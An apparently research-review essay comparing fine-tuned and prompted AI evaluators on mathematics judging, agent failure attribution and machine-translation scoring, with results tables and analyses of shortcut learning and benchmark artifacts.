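| Base model | Untrained, weak answers | Untrained, strong answers | Change, untrained | Average change, old judges | Old judges' lead over untrained, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | −3.0 | −4.3 | 6 to 28 |
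| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | −4.7 | −3.0 | 13 to 26 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | −2.7 | −3.4 | 9 to 27 |

Even after the loss, the trained judges beat the models they were made from by 6 to 28 points. On MMLU-Pro, they kept a lead of 6 to 18 points. In eight of the nine mathematics cases, the old judge kept at least three quarters of the improvement that a refreshed judge would have given. The exception was Llama trained with DPO, which kept a little under half.

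The untrained models also lost accuracy on the strong answers, falling by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 points for the trained models. FutureProof on its own is therefore poor evidence that training makes a judge fragile. The comparison is rough, because the untrained models already scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing and had little room to fall.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. They prompted 15 models to check one another's answers one at a time, without training them as judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake,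 so its solution reads well even though the final answer is wrong.

Training on the wrong generation of answers also hurts a judge's performance, apart from any difference in difficulty. Untrained models find the weak answers easier to judge, but eight of the nine refreshed judges scored 1.3 to 3.4 points lower on weak answers than on strong ones. Each judge seems to learn something particular to the answers in its training set.

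Singh and colleagues did not identify what that is, but research on detecting AI-written text suggests one possible explanation. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors for mathematical writing, trained on text from 14 models and tested on a fifteenth. On proofs from unfamiliar models, a detector that used the LaTeX source (the code behind typeset mathematics) lost 11.0 points, while one that used the typeset page lost 6.8. The suggested reason is that models differ in small markup habits, such as the symbols they put around a formula, and these differences disappear when the page is typeset. A judge of mathematics answers could learn to rely on similar habits, although pairing answers from the same generator removes the most obvious differences.

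An evaluator that has learned to check the task itself should transfer better to new models' outputs. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small sets of Python checks from GPT-4.1's outputs. These checks often worked on other models' outputs too, raising F1 by up to 54.4 points, though in a few settings they brought no gain or a slight loss.

### What the comparison leaves out

Singh and colleagues show that training an 8B or 24B model as a judge is better than prompting the same model, even when the training answers are out of date. The untrained model is a weak baseline, because a team choosing between prompting and training would usually compare a small trained judge with the best large model it can afford to prompt. The paper does not report the accuracy of any large prompted model on the test pairs, including GPT-4o, which supplied the training judgments, so it leaves open whether either trained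 judge is better than prompting a much stronger model.

Some of the gain from training may also come from learning to work through the problem before answering, which a different prompt might have achieved without labels. The published judge prompt specifies a one-letter verdict and has no instruction to reason first, while the training judgments included explanations.

The generators are weak by current standards, since the best solved only half the problems. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that today's models would make subtler mistakes, so the loss could be larger now, but these figures don't show how large. Both sets of questions also have answers that a program can check. Essays and advice have no answer key, and a new model may change what good ones look like as well as how bad ones fail.

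### Older answers and new questions

A team that refreshes its judge may still need to score older systems, for instance to compare this year's results with last year's. Singh and colleagues measure how well the new judge does this as

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(refreshed) − Acc_weak(old)

The difference ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points on mathematics and from −0.2 to +1.4 on MMLU-Pro. A refreshed judge can therefore usually replace the old one with little loss.

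New questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. On average, the judges were about five points less accurate on unseen mathematics problems than on new answers to problems from their training set. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for the refreshed Mistral-24B trained with SFT and DPO together, and only one of the 18 comparisons showed no drop. The untrained models' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so the unseen problems were hardly any harder, and nearly all of the gap comes from training.

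If refusals behave at all like mathematics, familiar requests also account for part of the trained evaluators' high scores on SORRY-Bench.

### Retraining as a recurring cost

The least compute-intensive way to update a judge might be to continue training the old one. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges, training them for about 1,000 more steps on strong answers, while a judge trained from scratch took 2,800 steps.

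| Accuracy on strong answers (DPO, %) | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | Refreshed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

They conclude that further training largely removes the advantage of training from scratch. Their scores contradict this, because the judges trained from scratch remain 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. The near-zero figures they cite for two models are the further-trained judge's gain over the old judge, so the extra training achieved very little. With a different setting for how far DPO may move the model, the further-trained Ministral and Mistral-24B judges scored below the old judges they started from.

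On this evidence, keeping a trained judge current requires a full round of training for each new generation of systems. For mathematics, the labels cost little because a program can sample new answers and check them against the key. The remaining expense is the teacher model's explanations. Zhu and colleagues named the cost of GPT-4's judgments as the limit on making JudgeLM's dataset larger. Where only people can supply the labels, they have to read and mark thousands of new answers every time.

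These rounds could come often, since less than a year separates the weak generators (June to October 2024) from the strong ones (September 2024 to March 2025). A team could reasonably skip a round, because the average benefit on mathematics was about four points and the old judge still worked. A prompted evaluator needs no new training labels when the systems change, but its accuracy may change too, and checking it takes some labels.

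### Ranking two close systems

Whether a few points of lost accuracy matter depends on how the errors fall. Suppose a judge marks answers one at a time as right or wrong. If a system is right with probability a, and the judge accepts a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the system's measured score is

score = t·a + f·(1 − a)

If t and f are the same for every system, and t is larger than f, the scores are inaccurate but the order is correct. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) similarly proves that a judge that behaves the same way towards all systems is enough to recover the ranking when there are two possible marks, but not when there are three or more.

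A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if it accepts a larger share of one system's wrong answers. In an invented example, an older system is right 60% of the time and a newer one 58%. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from both, but it accepts 10% of the older system's wrong answers and 20% of the newer system's, because the newer system's wrong answers are more convincing. The older system scores 61.0% and the newer one 63.5%, so the worse system ranks higher. If the judge had accepted 10% of wrong answers from both, the newer system would have scored 59.3% and ranked below the older one.

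Both answers in each of Singh and colleagues' pairs come from the same generator, so their results don't show how often an old judge would misrank two systems. The risk of misranking is greatest when one system resembles the judge's training data and the other is newer. Prompted judges carry this risk too. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the 72B model accepted 32% of one generator's wrong answers and 83% of another's.

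Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, directly measured how changing the judge affects rankings, using only prompted judges. Five models compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests that users had already voted on. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges ordered two differently from the human ranking, two others differed on six, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15. Three of the five judges favoured systems from their own provider.

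Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this kind of error. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear enough gap in the human votes. The verdicts failed to settle on the human order for 6 pairs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, 8 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 with GPT-6 Luna.

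## Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

Singh and colleagues showed that trained judges learn something specific to their training answers, but did not identify it. A study of failed AI agents found such a cue and measured how moving it affects the judges.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often calling tools or other models, and its log can run to hundreds of steps. Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run and naming the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, define that step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. A developer can prompt a general model to find it, or train a judge on logs in which someone has marked the faulty step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), prompting a powerful model is expensive and can be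 unreliable on long logs. Training labels are also costly and often ambiguous, because finding the right step may take an expert.

### Logs with injected errors

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted only 184 annotated errors in Who&When, a collection of failed runs that experts had marked by hand. Several groups have therefore started to inject errors into successful runs, so that they know where each error is without labeling it by hand. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failed logs made this way. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly, causes an error at one step and lets the agent continue.

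In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these logs, all from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each log has 30 steps and one injected error. In one, the agent is looking for a book. At step 7 it notes that a drawer is empty and that it should keep searching. At step 8 it reasons that the book "has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa to put it down. A reader has to compare step 8 with the earlier steps to see that it is wrong.

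But the way the benchmark injects errors makes a much easier method possible. The pipeline adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resumes the run, and in ALFAgent the resumed steps contain no reasoning text. The reasoning therefore stops at the injected error. Picking the last step with reasoning identifies the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%), without reading any of the text.

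### Moving the cue

Xu and Gao used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the ALFAgent labels. They split the logs into five parts, keeping all logs of the same task together, and tested each judge only on tasks it had not seen. They trained each model twice with different random seeds.

The trained judges scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above prompted GPT-4.1, which scored 58.8%. Two other prompted models, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, scored 57.2% and 56.3%. Based on these figures, a team would choose training, and would probably pick the 1.5B model because it is cheaper to run.

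Xu and Gao tested whether the trained judges relied on the point where the reasoning stops by moving that point and leaving the error where it was. They had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fill each of the 6,540 empty reasoning fields after the errors with a sentence giving a purpose for the action at that step, without telling it which step was faulty. Reasoning now ran to step 30 in every log, and the agent's original text and actions were unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, with changes calculated before rounding.

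| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 48.2 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4 | 46.9 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (two runs) | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 5.5 | 6.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained (two runs) | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 | −97.7 and −99.0 |

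The Qwen3-8B results provide the control missing from Huang and colleagues' comparison of small trained judges with GPT-4. With the same prompt and logs, the same model loses 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 31 to 36 points after, so model size can't explain the difference. The familiar and altered material differ only in the added sentences, which was not the case in Zubiaga and colleagues' before-and-after test. Size may still affect how much a judge relies on the cue, since the 1.5B judges lost almost their entire score.

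The added text could have confused the trained judges for some other reason, so Xu and Gao ran several checks. A simple classifier that scores each step by its own words, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points. The new text alone therefore seems to account for only a small part of the trained judges' losses. When Xu and Gao instead added a stock sentence, unrelated to the task, to every step after the error, the trained judges lost between 1.3 and 59.2 points. When they added it to every step before the error, which leaves the stopping point in place, the two trained judges they tested lost no points. Those two judges also lost no points when the reasoning at the faulty step was reworded.

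At most 8.4% of the judges' answers moved to step 30, the last step with reasoning, so the judges were not simply picking that step. Every answer that became wrong named a step after the error, mostly towards the end of the log. A tester who counted only the answers that followed the cue to its new position would have concluded that the judges were sound. The fall in accuracy is the better measure, provided that a judge or classifier that can't use the cue is tested on the same altered logs for comparison.

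The trained 8B judges still beat every prompted judge on the altered logs, but this is weak evidence that they had learned to check one step against another, because the simple word classifier found the faulty step in all 311 original logs without comparing steps. Some injected errors are easy to recognise. When the error was a loop, for example, the reasoning usually began with "Repetitive loop". Yet the classifier scored 98.4% after Xu and Gao deleted such phrases and retrained it, and it gave high weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". These words may be traces of the injection, or the mistakes may be plain enough for a careful reader to spot from the faulty step alone. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

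### Why the held-out test did not reveal it

During fine-tuning, a model can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to why the label is correct. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, an object's location happened to predict its category, and the network learned location instead of shape. Test pictures from the same source had the same pattern, so a network that used location scored as well as one that used shape.

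In 99.7% of the ALFAgent logs, the last step with reasoning is the faulty one, so a judge that relies on this cue alone would be right just as often. Its accuracy will be about the same on any part of the logs that a tester holds out, because one pipeline produced them all. Testing on separate tasks prevents a judge from memorising tasks but leaves the cue intact. Smolagents, another agent in the same benchmark, almost always writes reasoning to the end of its log, and in its logs the cue identifies the faulty step only 52.1% of the time.

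A larger test of the same kind would not help show whether a judge checks the steps or uses the cue, because only one of the 311 ALFAgent logs breaks the rule.

Other trained evaluators learn shortcuts too. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, can learn to favour length, formatting and confident wording. The preference for polished answers that Huang and colleagues found may have a similar origin, though part of it seems to come from the base models.

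Prompted judges also respond to irrelevant features. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that changing superficial cues shifted the verdicts of every model it tested. In Who&When Pro's logs from EVA, an agent that answers questions about videos, GPT-4.1 named the final step as the faulty one in 744 of 748 cases, although nearly half of the errors were one step earlier. These tendencies come from a prompted judge's general training. Fine-tuning also teaches a judge cues that happen to predict one set of labels, and these cues are the most likely to fail in a new context.

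### Injected and natural failures

Xu and Gao's second comparison uses AFTraj, which Zhang and colleagues built for AgentForesight. It contains logs of agents working on coding, mathematics and "agentic" tasks such as searching the web to answer questions. About two thirds of its failures were injected, and the rest occurred naturally. For the natural failures, a language model proposed possible faulty steps, and further calls to a model checked them.

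An evaluator reads each AFTraj log one turn at a time. When it judges that an error has occurred, it raises an alarm and names the turn. Xu and Gao trained two simple classifiers on 1,264 logs from other tasks and compared them with prompted models. One is a word classifier that uses only the current turn. The other is a probe that passes the log so far through Qwen3-8B, whose weights stay fixed, and classifies the model's internal state. The table shows how often each evaluator named the correct turn, in percent.

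| Evaluator | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, trained | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B, trained | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 38.0 | 58.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The trained probe has the highest overall score, but it owes this to the mix of failures in the test. If a share w of the failures is injected, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in points is

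lead = 13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

The prompted model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would tie with the fine-tuned model if 63.0% of the failures were injected; in the test, 66.3% are. That percentage is uncertain because the test is small, with a 95% interval from 38% to 92%. At an even split of injected and natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by 4.9 points. A team debugging its own agent has only natural failures, and on those DeepSeek V4 Pro leads by almost 24 points.

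Part of the contrast may come from the type of task. Every coding failure in AFTraj is injected, while most agentic failures are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures in the test, the probe's advantage on injected errors over natural ones shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, a gap that could be due to chance. But on the 46 natural failures in that group, prompted Qwen3-8B still beat the probe by about 22 points.

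Xu and Gao looked for traces of injection in a larger set of 468 agentic failures. They compared a classifier that reads a turn's words with one that sees mainly its position, length and speaker. The word-based classifier was more accurate on injected errors (64.2% against 44.6%), but reading the words did not help on natural errors (58.1% against 63.1%). Injected errors therefore seem to have recognisable wording even when the type of task is the same.

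The source of the errors may matter less among prompted models. *DataTrace* (2026) compared three GPT models on faults in data systems and found the same ranking on 258 injected faults as on repeated runs of ten real incidents, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

### Would cleaner labels solve the problem?

The losses of 31 to 99 points don't show how much trained evaluators lose elsewhere, because they may stem from a flaw in the benchmark. Of the eight text-based agents in Who&When Pro, only ALFAgent has missing reasoning, an accident of how one pipeline resumed it. A judge trained on better data might learn to check the steps.

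There is also some evidence that training on injected errors carries over to natural failures in other agents. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B judge on AFTraj and tested it on Who&When, which contains such failures. The judge scored 57.7%, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1 and 36.6% for the same model before training. Kong and colleagues also report gains on Who&When after training on injected errors. *AgenTracer* reports that its trained 8B judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 points.

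The 7B judge's result is less impressive than it looks. The three percentages match 15 correct answers out of 26, 16 out of 42 and 15 out of 41, so they appear to cover only the logs in which each judge raised an alarm. If so, training made the alarms more reliable but did not help the judge find more faulty steps. On AFTraj, the judge's F1 lead over the best prompted model was 27 points in mathematics and 30 in coding, where most or all failures are injected, but only 7 on agentic tasks, where most are natural.

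Cleaner labels are also hard to produce, because removing one cue can leave others. The word classifier found 95.2% of the errors in the smolagents logs, even though the reasoning there doesn't stop at the error. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in their own data on agents with unnecessary permissions. In one of six sources, a rule based only on list order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. They also set five conditions for injected errors, including that no trivial rule can detect the injection and that people confirm the fault is real. Neither of their two injected data sets has met all five.

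Human labels on natural failures would avoid the traces of injection, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, so a label naming a single step may partly reflect the annotator's choice. Text written by people can also contain cues to the answer. Xu and Gao cite earlier tests of whether one sentence follows from another, in which models could predict the answer from the second sentence alone.

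Better data can make a shortcut less likely, but a judge that relies on one can still score high on held-out data from the same source. Testers can easily check for a shortcut by moving a cue, since the faulty step stays the same and the logs don't need new labels. This works only for cues they have thought of. A test on natural failures from a different agent needs new labels, but it can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

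## Scoring translations in new subject areas and languages

For machine translation, unlike failure attribution, researchers have collected expert ratings in a subject area that the trained evaluators had not seen in training, and have compared several kinds of evaluator on it. Most of the data comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where people rate the output of competing translation systems and researchers check how well automatic evaluators, called metrics, agree with those ratings.

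### Four kinds of metric

The oldest metrics measure text overlap with a reference, a translation of the same source, usually by a professional. BLEU counts the word sequences that the translation shares with the reference, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. Neither is trained, and both penalise a good translation that uses different words. In an example from *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), BLEU treats the American spelling "draft" as a wrong word because the reference has "draught".

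BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. An encoder turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. For every word in the translation, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Matching each reference word to the most similar word in the translation gives the recall, and the final score is the F1 of the two. The encoder was trained on ordinary text, not on ratings of translations.

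COMET is trained on human ratings of translations, most of them from earlier WMT contests. It encodes the source, the translation and the reference as three vectors and passes them to a small network, which learns to predict the human rating. GEMBA instead prompts a general language model to score the translation.

The human ratings come from several methods. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters give each translation a score from 0 to 100. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error, and a formula converts the marks into a score, usually by counting one penalty point for each minor error and five for each major one. In error span annotation (ESA), annotators mark the errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

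A metric trained under one scoring rule may therefore have to predict scores given under another. Juraska and colleagues handle this in MetricX-25, Google's trained metric, by adding the name of the scoring rule to each input. They trained the model on direct assessments and MQM ratings together, and it predicted each type of score about as well as a model trained for that type alone. The method needs training ratings for every rule, or for a very similar one.

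### The biomedical test

In 2022 the WMT organisers described trained metrics as robust to different subject areas. But WMT often reuses the same areas, such as news, so the training and test material were alike. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on summaries of biomedical papers. Linguists with experience of medical texts made about 25,000 MQM judgments, covering 21 translation systems and 11 translation directions.

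Each metric's score is its Kendall correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if the two rank all translations identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation also depends on the translations, so a metric could score differently on the biomedical and WMT sets even if it were equally accurate on both. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments (mostly single sentences) had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT set.

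To allow for this, Zouhar and colleagues compared each metric's gain over text overlap:

gain = correlation of the metric − average correlation of BLEU, chrF and TER

TER, another overlap metric, counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. Because these three metrics are not trained on any subject area, Zouhar and colleagues assumed that a change of area would not affect their quality.

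| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap, average of three | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET, trained on MQM ratings as well | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT, another trained metric | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
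| GEMBA, prompted | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

The average gain of the seven trained metrics in the study fell by about two thirds, from 0.145 to 0.051, while BERTScore's gain fell by about a fifth.

The assumption about text overlap is doubtful, because the correlations of the three overlap metrics changed in different directions. On the biomedical texts, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. But COMET can be compared with BERTScore without a baseline. The MQM-trained COMET's lead over BERTScore shrank from 0.112 to 0.022, and the other version's lead shrank from 0.093 to 0.057. Trained metrics therefore did lose some of their advantage, although the exact amount is uncertain.

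GEMBA lost its entire gain here even though it uses prompting, which complicates the case against training. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain the loss because GEMBA relied on closed models whose training data is unknown. WMT's texts and ratings are public, so some of them may have been in that training data, which would have raised GEMBA's WMT score.

COMET's better version also kept the highest correlation on biomedical texts, at 0.284, against 0.227 for BERTScore and 0.213 for BLEU. A team choosing among these metrics for medical translation would therefore have done best with COMET, even though BERTScore's correlation dropped less.

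### What new labels added

COMET's weakness on biomedical text seems to come from its training on ratings rather than from an encoder that knew too little biomedical language. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by training the encoder further on biomedical text, without ratings. BERTScore, which can use the same encoder, improved, but COMET did not.

COMET was weaker on biomedical texts from the start. That training did not make it lose an ability it already had, as seems to have happened to Zubiaga and colleagues' 70B judge. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with different amounts of WMT data, its biomedical score never dropped sharply. The score was 0.282 after one pass through the direct assessments and 0.280 after an additional pass through the MQM ratings.

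Without biomedical judgments, the retrained COMET had a biomedical correlation of 0.287. Adding 1,000 of them raised it to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The first thousand brought more than 60% of the improvement, and each later thousand added about 0.003 on average. Specialists paid $27.50 to $37.50 an hour made these judgments, so a team could reasonably stop collecting them early, or use them to correct a metric's average scores instead of retraining it.

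The study covers only one unfamiliar subject area, and it tests how well metrics rank individual translations but not whole translation systems.

### Ranking systems and ranking single translations

A metric can be good at one of these and poor at the other. Suppose that its score for a translation is

score = true quality + bias towards the system + random error

Averaging a metric's scores over many segments reduces its random error but not its bias. In an invented example, two systems differ by 2 points in quality on a 100-point scale, and a metric's random error on each segment has a standard deviation of 20 points. On one segment where the translations differ by 2 points, the metric picks the better one 53% of the time. Over 400 segments, it ranks the two systems correctly about 92% of the time. A second metric with little random error could score single segments far more accurately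 but still rank the systems wrongly if it added 3 points to every translation from the weaker system.

This distinction matters for the results of WMT25, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The contest covered 16 language pairs, including English into Maasai and Bhojpuri. The system-level score measures how closely the conclusions drawn from a metric's scores about pairs of translation systems match those drawn from human ratings, including how certain the conclusions are. The segment-level score compares pairs of translations of the same segment and gives the share that the metric orders as people did, with ties counted. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with references.

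| Metric | Type | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | Prompted, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | Prompted, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
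| chrF | Text overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | Trained | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Prompted models ranked whole systems best. On single segments, the top three were simple metrics that compare the translation with a reference, ahead of both the trained metrics and the language models. Trained metrics had been among the strongest in earlier years, and Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising.

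They suggest several possible causes. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult source texts and used longer, paragraph-like segments, which left fewer to score in each language pair. The contest also covered more languages than before, with a wider range of translation quality. Lavie and colleagues checked whether their system-level measure was responsible by replacing it with an older one, but the ranking barely changed. They say the result needs further analysis. The organisers also used chrF to find the segments on which systems differed most, and people rated only those, which may have favoured text-overlap metrics.

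### Why the language models did worse on single segments

Part of the gap comes from access to reference translations. The general models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, scored translations without a reference, while chrF and BERTScore need one. TASER's segment score rose from 0.499 without a reference to 0.549 with one, close to BERTScore's.

Ties probably explain another part. One of the organisers' control metrics uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It scored 0.193, because it is right only when the human scores are also tied. Ordering every pair at random, without ties, would therefore score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored less than that, although it ranked whole systems very well, so it must have given the same mark to many translations that people rated differently. Prompting it to make finer distinctions might help.

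The segment scores are also an imperfect test, because they may partly reflect fluency rather than accuracy. Another control metric uses only the translation, so it cannot check the meaning against the source or a reference. It still scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1.

References help only when they are good. Lavie and colleagues compared the language pairs whose references people rated best with those whose references they rated relatively low. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower with the poorer references. Several language models scored higher on those pairs, by up to 0.20, while GPT-4.1's score changed by only 0.03.

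The metrics had no reference translations for two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai. On these pairs, MetricX-25 and GEMBA-v2 performed almost equally well on single segments (0.514 and 0.512), but GEMBA-v2 did much better on whole systems (0.764 against 0.583).

### Why trained metrics ranked systems poorly

The trained metrics are biased towards certain systems because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, and COMET is a popular target. Such a system can learn to produce translations that COMET overrates. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. Tuning therefore accounts for about half of the gap between them.

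Age may explain some of the rest, as it did for the mathematics judges. COMET-22 was trained mainly on ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019, when translation systems made different mistakes. But newer ratings alone do not seem to solve the problem. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings up to 2023 and started from a much newer and larger model, Gemma 3 12B, yet its reference version was only 0.018 ahead of COMET-22 on whole systems and level with it on segments.

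Some systems at WMT25 also translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, a type of failure new to the contest. For instance, some wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric, at its best threshold, could identify translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, Claude 4 reached an F1 of 73%, MetricX-25 49% and COMET-22 42%, while a second human annotator reached 86%. The pattern was less clear for Bhojpuri, where Claude 4 reached 61%, COMETKiwi, a trained metric that uses no reference, 58%, and GPT-4.1 only 39%.

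### Finding the errors themselves

A single score does not show a translator what to fix, so some metrics also mark the faulty words. None of them did this well in WMT25. The trained metric xCOMET-XXL had an average F1 of 12.6%, Google's trained GemSpanEval had 13.5%, and an entry that prompted OpenAI reasoning models with a few examples had 11.6%. A second human annotator had 47.5%.

By October 2026, prompted models had reached expert level on a similar task. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists each mark the errors in the same 600 Russian translations, two for each of 300 English segments from WMT. The researchers then compared the third linguist's marks with those of each of the other two, and scored every automatic evaluator the same way. A marked error counts as found if the evaluator's mark overlaps it by at least one character.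 The researchers' best prompts, called ORBIT, include two worked examples.

The ranking column below shows how often each evaluator correctly identified the better of two translations.

| Evaluator | Labelled examples in the prompt | Error detection, F1 (%) | Ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL, trained | – | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4, MQM guidelines | 0 | 32.8 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4, ESA guidelines | 0 | 36.2 | 53.7 |
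| GPT-5.2, detailed guidelines | 0 | 39.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.2, short guidelines | 2 | 45.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4, short guidelines (ORBIT) | 2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Three models combined (ORBIT) | 2 | 52.1 | 69.3 |
| Bilingual assessors, not professional translators | – | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Expert linguists | – | 45.5 | 75.3 |

With no labelled examples, the prompted models detected errors better than xCOMET but worse than the experts. At ranking translations, one of the three zero-shot prompts scored slightly above xCOMET and the other two scored below it. With two good examples added, the models matched the experts at detecting errors but still ranked translations less well than they did.

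In the comparison with xCOMET, Popov and colleagues used a stricter annotation protocol than WMT's, under which each linguist marked more than five errors per translation. WMT's annotators, who followed the ESA rule, found only 12.3% of those errors. xCOMET was trained on earlier MQM ratings and could not be given the new rule, whereas the prompts described it. The gap therefore reflects the flexibility of prompting as well as the greater ability of newer models.

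The wording of the zero-shot prompts also mattered. The detailed guidelines included short illustrations of each type of error, though no labelled translations. Without the illustrations, F1 fell from 39.3% to 31.2%, below the 34.2% that GPT-5.2 reached with much shorter instructions.

### Good and poor examples

Popov and colleagues compared three sources of examples for GPT-5.2. Examples with WMT25's annotations, converted to the new protocol, lowered F1 from 39.3% without examples to an average of 37.0%. Examples labelled by a single expert made little difference, at 38.8%. Only examples that several experts had labelled and agreed on consistently improved performance.

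The poor examples probably did harm because they left many errors unmarked, and a model that copies them will also mark too few. WMT's annotators spent about 68 seconds on each translation, while the experts took a median of 14 minutes.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Going from one example to eight barely changed the average score, though results varied less with two or more. But the final prompt required more labels than the two examples it contained. Those examples came from a pool of 96 translations that linguists had labelled together, and Popov and colleagues appear to have chosen their prompt design by its scores on the same 600 translations they used for their reported results. By Perez and colleagues' accounting, those labels also count towards the total the method needed.

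The team then tried the prompts on five other language pairs, keeping the English–Russian examples. The next table gives the F1 for error detection, in percent.

| Language pair and rating rule | Second human annotator | Short guidelines, no examples | Short guidelines, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 35.7 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
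| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 20.4 | 18.3 |

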